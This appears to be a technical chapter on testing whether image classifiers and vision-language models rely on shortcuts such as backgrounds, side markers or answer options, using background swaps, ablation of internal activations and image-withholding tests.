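A whole-image edit also cannot test whether a network relies on the colour of one object. Turning the kingfisher photograph grey removes both the blue of the bird and the green of the riverbank, so the tester has to recolour only the bird to test the effect of its plumage.

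### Swapping backgrounds

The background occupies a distinct part of an image, so a tester can cut out the object and paste it onto a different background. Cutting leaves marks in the image, so the test needs a baseline with the same marks.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a baseline from ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles. In one set of images, they pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class. In a second set, they used a background from a random class. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second.

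A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random background. Its background gap, the difference between the last two figures, was 6.0 points. Comparing random backgrounds with the originals would have given 19.9 points, but most of that difference comes from cutting and pasting and from losing the original scene. The background gap was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

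Individual cases can be much worse than this average gap suggests. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network output the background's class. A few backgrounds were especially effective, including one that made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% is a worst case because the researchers could try many backgrounds for each object, but a watermark or an unusual scene could have a similar effect in practice.

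Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on images with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the originals. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background helps to identify the object.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded backgrounds by how far they were from matching the object, instead of using only matching or random ones. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a generative model, and pasted in objects from classes increasingly distant from the original. They measured the distance between classes using ten trained classifiers. Each classifier has a vector of last-layer weights for every class, and two classes are close if their vectors point in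 similar directions.

Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 networks tested, including versions of CLIP, with a drop of 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the furthest. When shown backgrounds without any object, six representative networks still picked the missing object's exact class, out of 1,000 classes, 13.3% of the time on average.

The scale comes from image classifiers, so using it to test classifiers risks circularity. Bersch and colleagues checked this with distances from networks trained without labels, and accuracy still fell as distance grew. The pattern was not the same with distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy or on text. The scale thus seems to measure how different two classes look to a classifier more than how unrelated they are in meaning. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, mostly of places made or used by people.

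### Waterbirds and the worst group

Most research on how to reduce reliance on backgrounds uses a shortcut that researchers plant in the training data, so they know which feature the network should ignore. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the best-known example, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a duck, or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

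This creates four groups of very different sizes, whose shares *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives as follows:

| Group | Share of training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% |

The smallest group has only 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images to measure performance on the rare combinations.

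Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network does worst on. A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of images if the groups appeared in their training proportions, but wrong for every bird in the two rare groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Penalising large weights more strongly lowered the average to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy to 21.3%.

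To raise the worst-group accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO, a training method that reduces the error of the worst group rather than the average error. It requires a background label for every training image. With group DRO alone, the accuracy was 76.9%. The networks had fitted all the training images perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the method had almost no training error left to correct. With the stronger penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every image, and group DRO raised the accuracy to 84.6%. Stopping training early gave 86.0%.

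More recent figures are higher. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for group DRO and 92.3% for DFR, which needs group labels only in the validation data. Both methods have average accuracies slightly above 93%, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy has almost disappeared.

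Balancing the groups helps, but the result also depends on which examples are chosen. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studied how to choose a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, or 63.7% with a larger share of birds on the "wrong" background. With those same larger shares, choosing the easiest examples gave 64.0%, but choosing the hardest gave 52.2%, which removed the gain.

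These results also show why worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on the background. A network can do badly on waterbirds on land because it relies on the forest background, or because it learned too little from 56 examples about how those birds look. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water helps, since the kind of bird is the same and mainly the background differs. The outlines of the birds are available, so a tester can also paste each test bird onto both a lake and a forest. The change in the logit margin between the two matched images is a D for the background.

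## Removing features inside the network

A tester can paste a bird onto a new background because the bird has a clear outline, but cannot edit a patient's sex out of an X-ray in the same way. Sex affects the size of the heart, the shape of the ribcage and probably other things that nobody has listed. The tester can instead use ablation to remove information about sex from the network's activations, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

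Ablation also tests whether the network uses the information it encodes, which a successful probe does not show. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare a probe to an apparatus that measures the ripples in a pond to work out which block letters someone threw in. The ripples carry that information, but nothing in the pond depends on it.

### From location to measurement

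An ablation has four steps:

1. Locate the activity that carries the feature. This may be a single unit, all the activations at certain positions in the image, an attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer), or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units.
2. Run the network on the input as far as that activity and replace the activity with another value.
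3. Run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.
4. Measure the drop in the logit, D = z_c(x) − z_c(x with the activity replaced), and repeat for many inputs.

For the first step, the tester can train a probe, or run a few matched pairs through the network and see which activations differ. Strong activity alone is a poor guide to how much a unit contributes. A unit with an activation of 10 adds only 0.1 to the next layer if its weight there is 0.01, while a unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 adds 2. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) use ablations of many units at once to measure this mismatch between activity and contribution in artificial networks (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*).

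A mistake in the first step changes what D measures. For example, if a unit responds to both the side marker and the collarbone, ablating it measures the network's reliance on the two together.

### What to put in place of the activity

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing activity inside a network. The replacement deletes the information that the activity carried about the input, which is the effect the tester wants to measure. It can also mislead, or "spoof", the later layers, either by indicating a different input or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Spoofing inside the network corresponds to missingness bias at the input.

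The usual replacements are:

- zero,
- the mean of the activity over a dataset,
- the activity from another input, chosen at random (resampling),
- the activity from a matched input that differs only in the feature under test.

Suppose one unit in an X-ray network has an activation of 6 when the side marker is in the style of the positive images and 4 when it is in the style of the negative ones. The COVID-19 logit is 2 × (activation − 5), plus 1 from the rest of the image. For an X-ray with the positive marker, the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If both markers are equally common in the dataset, the replacements give these results:

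| Replacement | New activation | New logit | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −9 | 12 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampling | 6 or 4 | 3 or −1 | 0 or 4, average 2 |
| Same X-ray with the negative marker | 4 | −1 | 4 |

No real X-ray gives this unit an activation of 0, so the D of 12 mostly measures spoofing. The mean and the matched pair are both reasonable, but the mean shows the effect of giving the network no information about the marker, while the matched pair shows the effect of a marker that points the other way.

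Here mean ablation and resampling give the same result on average because the logit is linear in the activation. In a real network they can differ widely. The mean of two typical activation patterns may be a pattern that no input produces. A later layer may also respond to how far the activation is from its mean, and mean ablation would then always set that response to its minimum. Resampling keeps the values realistic, but any single draw can be misleading, so the tester has to average over many.

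### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a fifth replacement, the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, optimal ablation uses

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x with A = a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the intact network's prediction and L is a measure of how far the ablated network's prediction is from it. The same constant replaces the component for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one.

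No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, amounts to drawing a constant at random. If three equally likely constants cause losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, resampling has an average loss of 0.6, while the best constant has a loss of 0.2 or less. Since all these replacements delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute the difference, here at least 0.4, entirely to spoofing.

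They measured this in GPT-2-small, an early language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the matched prompts, they replaced the names with other names. They ablated each attention head and each MLP block (a part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and compared the losses:

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with matched pairs |
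|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched pair | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this calculation, about 89% of the loss that zero ablation measured for the median component was an artefact, as was about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation. The artefact also changed the ranking of the components, since the ranking from zero ablation agreed much less with the one from matched pairs than the ranking from the optimal constant did.

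There is no formula for a*, so the tester has to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying the inside of networks, starts the search at the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The search stops early if the loss on separate validation data has not improved for 150 steps.

Optimal ablation can also hide reliance. If 99% of the test X-rays have the positive marker, the best constant for the unit above will be close to 6. The later layers would then receive about the same value as they do when the marker is positive, so D would be close to zero for most images. Mean ablation has the same weakness. Both methods need a dataset in which the feature takes its different values about equally often.

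For a feature on the developers' list, a matched pair is usually the best choice if the tester can make one. The matched activity still contains information about the input, which Li and Janson count as a drawback. This is an advantage when testing one feature, because the rest of the input should stay the same. The optimal constant is more useful when nobody can make matched pairs, as with the patient's sex.

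### Removing a direction

A network rarely dedicates a unit to a feature such as sex. The information is more often spread across many units, and a linear probe finds it by taking a weighted sum of their activations. The weights define a direction v. If v has length 1 and h is the list of activations, the tester removes the direction with

h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the activity along v is h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose activity along v is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This subtraction is zero ablation in one direction. To set the activity along v to its mean instead, the tester adds v multiplied by the mean of h · v to h′.

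One direction seldom holds all the information about a feature, so a second probe can often still recover the feature after the first probe's direction is removed. Iterative nullspace projection removes the second probe's direction too, and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than guessing. LEACE, a later method, works in one step and changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering the feature.

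*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of removal to test reliance. The researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its word predictions became. How well a probe could recover a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt those predictions.

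Removing a direction can leave part of a feature in place if the network also encodes the feature in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, add that a feature may already have affected other activity by the time the tester erases it, so the output can still depend on it after every linear probe fails.

Removing a probe's direction from the network removes too much if the probed feature is correlated with the intended one in the probe's training data. Suppose that data consists of X-rays in which most of the men are ill and most of the women are healthy. A probe for sex can succeed partly by detecting disease, so removing its direction also removes signs of disease. The diagnosis changes, and the tester wrongly concludes that the network relies on sex. The tester should therefore train the probe on data in which illness is equally common in both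 sexes.

### Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder

A probe can only look for a feature that the tester has named. A sparse autoencoder needs no such name. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h = b + Σ_i f_i d_i + e.

Here b is a constant, d_i is the i-th direction in the dictionary, f_i is how strongly it is present, and e is the part of h the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For any given input, most of the f_i are zero. People try to work out what a direction responds to by inspecting the inputs on which it is strongly active. To ablate direction i, the tester subtracts f_i d_i from h and leaves everything else, including e, unchanged.

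In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method on a classifier that predicted from a short biography whether the person was a nurse or a professor. In its training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. A classifier that used only gender would classify every training biography correctly, but only half of those in a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

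The researchers estimated which directions affected the classifier's output most, read the passages that activated each one, and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Afterward, the classifier's answers on balanced biographies followed the profession much more closely and gender much less. This shows that the classifier had relied on the ablated directions. The result also depends on people being able to tell what a direction responds to, which is easier for pronouns than for faint patterns in tissue.

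Later work has found that these directions can miss some of the cases their labels cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined directions that seemed to respond to all words starting with a particular letter. Some of those words did not activate the direction, because a more specific direction for the word itself had absorbed the information. Ablating a direction labelled "female" might therefore leave gender intact in the cases that a narrower direction covers. Some of the information may also be in e, which the ablation doesn't change. A large D is thus better evidence than a small one. To check a small D, the tester can train a probe on the activations after the ablation to see whether the feature is still recoverable.

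### Following a cue through the layers

Information about the river behind a kingfisher enters the network at the river's position in the image. The later layers of a convolutional network then mix it with activity from wider regions, and attention in a transformer can copy it to any other token, including the class token. Many vision transformers compute the answer from this extra token, which belongs to no image patch. If a tester ablates only the river's position in a late layer, the network may still base its answer on a copy elsewhere.

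Wang and Lu measure how far this has gone at each layer. Their paper is a new preprint that has not been peer reviewed. For a cue q, they run the network once on the image x and once on a matched image without q, and store the activations of every layer. They then return to the first run and, at one layer, replace only the activations at the cue's position with those from the second run. The remaining layers process this patched activity. The score is

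W = [z_c(x) − z_c(patched)] / [z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)].

W is the D for removing the cue from one place in one layer, divided by the D for removing it from the input. Suppose the logit is 4.0 for the full image and 1.0 without the river. If patching an early layer lowers the logit to 1.6, then W = (4.0 − 1.6)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. If patching a late layer lowers it only to 3.7, then W = 0.1.

A W near 1 means that replacing the activity at the cue's position reproduces nearly the whole effect of removing the cue from the image. A W near 0 means that the replacement has almost no effect. In that case the cue's influence must reach the output by another route, because the researchers only include cues whose removal from the image lowers the logit by at least 0.5.

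The researchers tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object usually match the label. They define "lock-in" as a W of 0.2 or less in at least three successive layers. Lock-in occurred for 86% to 93% of the cues, depending on the network and dataset, and its median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

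They also calculated what share of the difference between the two runs was still at the cue's position. In about 80% to 89% of the cases where they could date both events, this share had fallen to half its starting value before lock-in began. This order partly results from the thresholds, since the share only has to halve while W has to fall to 0.2.

### How much of the lock-in is real

Some of the lock-in in the transformer follows from the design of the test, because Wang and Lu never replace the class token. If the final answer comes from that token alone, as is common, patching the other tokens after the last layer cannot change the answer, so W must be 0 there. W must also become small at some earlier point, as the class token collects the information that determines the answer. The result is useful because it shows when the class token has collected most of the cue's effect, but some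 lock-in is expected.

The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising. This network averages its last layer's activations over all positions and then applies a linear step to get the logits. In the last layer, W is therefore exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the replaced positions. For Waterbirds, these are all the cells that are at least a quarter background. If W stays at 0.2 or less through the last layer, at least 80% of the background's effect must come from the few remaining cells, which the bird fills almost entirely. This is possible because units in late layers respond to wide regions, but someone should check it independently.

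Removing the background in Waterbirds also means replacing it with one of the opposite kind, such as replacing a forest with a lake. The denominator of W therefore combines the effects of removing the forest and adding the lake. The marker swap in the X-rays similarly combined two effects.

As controls, Wang and Lu tried a sham edit, which replaced a background with another of the same kind, and separately patched random or neighbouring regions of the same size as the cue. The sham edit and the random regions did not reproduce the pattern, but the neighbouring regions partly did. A control region must fit outside the cue, which is impossible when a background covers more than half of the image. Wang and Lu left out such cases, so the region controls provide more evidence about small objects than about backgrounds.

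Enlarging the patched area delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it. Images that locked in early under one method of choosing the replacement background tended to do so under the other (rank correlation 0.79 over 2,312 images), although the median difference in lock-in depth between the two methods was 11% of the network.

They also trained a module to rebuild what the activity at the cue's position would have been without the cue. The network answered correctly for 94.1% of images when the module acted one layer before lock-in, and for 89.2% when it acted one layer after. This supports the advice to intervene early, but it is weaker support for the theory, because the module edits the same positions as the patching test and so would likely lose its effect in the same layers.

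### When later layers compensate

A network can also change its behaviour in response to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion weights. They prompted it for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final step converts the total into logits, so the researchers could calculate how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's answer. They also ablated each layer by substituting activity from 15 other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. The researchers had expected it to fall by at least that much, because an ablation should also disrupt the layers that use the missing output.

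This happened in their examples because other layers partly made up for the loss. After they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less.

Suppose a layer contributes 3.0 to the logit. When the tester ablates it, one later layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.0 and another's rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The logit therefore falls by only 3.0 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9.

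This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so favors networks with backup units, so dropout can't explain its self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families and sizes of model when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect.

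Part of the recovery after an ablation came from the model dividing its running total by a measure of that total's overall size before the final step. If the ablation reduces that size from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, even if no other component takes over the lost function.

To detect compensation, the tester can record the activity of the later layers in the intact run and hold it at the recorded values during the ablation. In the example, the logit would then fall by the full 3.0. A large gap between this drop and the ordinary D is a sign of compensation.

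The smaller figure may be right. If the later layer compensates by using the lung more, the network can do without the marker. If it uses a second copy of the marker's information, the small D understates the network's reliance on the marker. To tell these cases apart, the tester can also ablate the marker's information in the later layer. D should stay small in the first case and rise in the second.

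### When the damage is general

An ablation can also produce a large D by damaging something the network uses to process every input. Activity that encodes sex may also help to set the overall brightness scale of the image, so removing it may leave the network unable to diagnose anything correctly. Millière and Buckner therefore require that the change in behaviour fit the hypothesis about the feature, and that departure from the training conditions alone not explain it.

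The first control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, as Elazar and colleagues did for each property. This comparison may still be unfair, because with 768 units a random direction holds on average 1/768 of the variation in the activity, while the direction for a prominent feature can hold much more. Removing the random direction then changes the activity less, and so does less damage regardless of what it encodes. A stricter control moves the activity in a random direction by the same distance as removing the feature does.

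A second control is to apply the same ablation to inputs that lack the feature. Here are some invented values of D for the X-ray network:

| Ablation | X-rays with the marker | Same X-rays, marker cropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Marker direction | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Random direction, equal change | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Only about 0.4 of the 2.4 drop is specific to the marker, because the same ablation causes nearly as large a drop when the marker is absent. Without that comparison, a tester would conclude that the network relies heavily on the marker.

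This control isn't available for sex, since every patient has a sex. The tester can instead check the network's other outputs. If the network also detects broken ribs, and its accuracy on those falls sharply too, the removal probably damaged the network generally. As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model as a separate input. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is a good explanation for the original drop.

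### Removing several parts at once

Ablating one part at a time misses any feature that two parts carry in duplicate, just as covering one cue at a time misses redundant cues in an image. In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2021) ablated every unit and connection, singly and in combination, in a small network that played a classic arcade game. The single ablations gave biased results, and the combinations revealed contributions that the single ones had missed. Because the network was small, this suggests that the problem is not limited to large, highly redundant models.

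Shortcuts in image classifiers also seem to be spread across the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of network into six blocks each and compared training on clean and skewed data. In one skewed dataset, almost every photograph had a handwritten digit in the corner that matched its class. To measure how much each block contributed to the shortcut, they trained networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data.

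No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy on clean images, and the blocks' separate contributions generally did not add up to 100%, so the blocks must interact. The early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, and the later ones mostly lost the intended features. Because this experiment changes what the blocks learn, it shows where a shortcut forms, but not which activity would have to be removed from a trained network to stop it from using the shortcut.

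A tester cannot try every combination in a large network, but can start by ablating all the candidates together. If D is large, the tester can then restore them one at a time, or sample random subsets of them and average each part's contribution, as the Shapley value does. Each ablated set needs a random set of the same size as a control, because removing more of a network does more general damage.

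If D is small even with all the candidates removed, the tester may have missed some copies. A new probe on the last layer can check for this. If the probe still recovers the patient's sex after the ablation, the information is still in the network, and the small D is no evidence that the network makes its predictions without it.

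## Testing language models and models that read images

Ablation requires access to a network's activations, but the companies behind the largest language models usually let outsiders only send prompts and read replies, so testers mostly return to editing the input. The bird classifier had one task, so its developers could list the intended features in one table. A language model answers medical questions, sorts job applications and writes code, and a feature that is essential in one prompt may be irrelevant in another. For example, a patient's sex matters to a question about pelvic pain but not to one about a broken wrist. The tester therefore has to specify which features the model should use for each kind of question.

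Long prompts also tend to repeat information, so removing one copy may have no effect. Many models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Testers without access to the logits usually replace D with the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the answer changes after an edit.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers can read this reasoning, which an X-ray classifier does not produce, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

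### Withholding the image

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and processes them together with the question's tokens. The simplest test of whether it needs the image is to remove the image, keep the question and answer options, and compare the model's accuracy with and without the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images. Four of the six models they tested had these accuracies:

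| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

A doctor could answer some of these questions from the description alone, so a high score without the image is not necessarily a fault. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians select 175 NEJM questions that need the image, many of which ask only for the diagnosis. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of them correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.

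If GPT-5 could answer some of the questions without the image and guessed the rest at random, it could answer about 22% of them, since 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38. The questions and options must therefore contain some information about the answers, or GPT-5 must have been trained on some of the questions. Its score fell by 50 questions without the image, so it got at least 50 right with the image and wrong without it. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 ignores the image when it has one.

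Changing the answer options helps to show what information a model uses to answer without the image. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so it had apparently inferred some answers from the original combination of options. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. Reordering the options also lowered its accuracy without the image, from 37.7% to 32.0%, but the difference was only ten questions and could be due to chance.

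### Answers about images that do not exist

A model that receives no image may still describe one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such a description a "mirage" if it shows no sign of doubt. They sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

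They also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. For example, a model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the image and 50% without it has kept 71% of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 50%. Subtracting the chance score from both figures before calculating the ratio corrects for this.

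A small language model was trained on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The text of those questions therefore predicts the answers very well, but this result doesn't show whether another model relies on the text when it also has the X-ray.

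The wording of the test can also affect the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they didn't tell it. They suggest that the model works differently when it is not told, though they call this explanation inferential. It is useful to run both versions, because a test that tells the model to guess can underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

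Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the procedure also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so cleaning would remove about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. The remaining questions also tend to be ones whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

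### Swapping the image

Models differ widely in what they do when the image is removed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about findings on X-rays. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer. When they replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, every answer it gave was "no", so some of its answers stayed correct only because "no" was right for those patients.

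Their main test was to swap in another patient's X-ray while keeping the question fixed. In one swap the new patient has the same diagnosis for the finding in question, and in the other the opposite diagnosis. A perfect reader would never change a correct answer in the first case and always change it in the second. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed:

| Model | Same diagnosis | Opposite diagnosis | Difference |
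|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed with the image, but hardly more often when the diagnosis changed than when it stayed the same. A tester who had used only one kind of swap could have wrongly concluded that Mistral was reading the X-ray. The difference between the two rates also depends on how well a model reads images, so a model that relies entirely on the image but reads it badly will also get a low figure.

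Accuracy would have been a poor way to rank these models. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, was right on 55.3% of the 2,297 questions it answered and scored higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on the part of the question set where the right answer was always "yes".

For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues also replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, and counted that option as correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it had learned to pair familiar images with answers. But the text was unchanged, so the 51.7% also suggests that GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

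### When the text already contains the answer

In a hospital, the prompt may contain a radiologist's report as well as the X-ray. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested how the report affects MedGemma-27B's answers. They took 3,199 X-rays from 293 patients, asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each, and swapped the X-ray for another, nearly always from the same patient. The swap changed 20.94% of the answers when the prompt had no report, but only 4.26% when it included one. In a smaller version of the test, warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

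The report and the X-ray are redundant cues, like the marker and the cloudy area in the earlier example. The low figure would be acceptable in a tool that answers questions about reports, but not in one meant to catch a radiologist's mistakes.

Because this model's weights are public, the researchers could also measure the log-odds of "yes" against "no". With the report present and a slightly different prompt, only 4.7% of answers flipped after the swap, but the log-odds moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of cases. The flip rate had missed most of the model's sensitivity to the image. The flips that did occur were about as common when the finding's label stayed the same as when it changed, so they are poor evidence that the model was checking the X-ray for that finding. (The labels themselves came from reports, which makes this comparison less certain.)

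Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may produce models that neglect the image. The training loss measures how badly a model predicts the answers. For the best possible model that ignores the image, the loss exceeds that of the best model overall by

I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question alone leaves both answers equally likely, ignoring the image costs 0.69 in the usual units. If the question makes one answer 95% likely, it costs only 0.20, so training has much less reason to favour a model that looks.

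Training data also rarely include a missing or wrong image, so models aren't taught to point one out. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and mismatched images to the training data, paired with refusals to answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But the models also sometimes declined to answer about valid images, at rates of 3.5% to 25% over four runs of one model.

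If a model gives the same answer with and without a valid image, these tests cannot show whether it used the image, because it may have relied on the image in one run and the text in the other. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a comparison of the two answers as only a proxy for image use.

### Withholding the question

The same test works on pure text if the tester deletes the question from a multiple-choice exam and shows the model only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 language models this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

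Some of this success came from crude cues. One question was how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, but did so because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the right answer was also a kitchen item, and the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

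But the models more often wrote reasoning that used real knowledge, such as ruling out false statements or inferring the missing question. When they tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when their answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw. This seems right, although such success is still a problem for anyone using the benchmark to measure whether a model understands questions.

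*From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct hidden medical questions from their four answer options, and the strongest model reconstructed about 25% of them. In the ordinary exam, a model's accuracy on the questions it could not reconstruct stayed close to its overall score, so reconstruction cannot explain most of that score.

The study also had the models answer the questions without seeing the options. Larger models' average lead over smaller ones from the same companies grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the options had been helping the smaller models more. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance on open questions if the models could reason only before they saw the options.

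### Changing the order of the answers

The tests so far remove something that should matter. The tester can also change something that should not, such as the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four of the smaller language models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They rotated the options through every position and counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same content each time:

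| Model | Accuracy | Questions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

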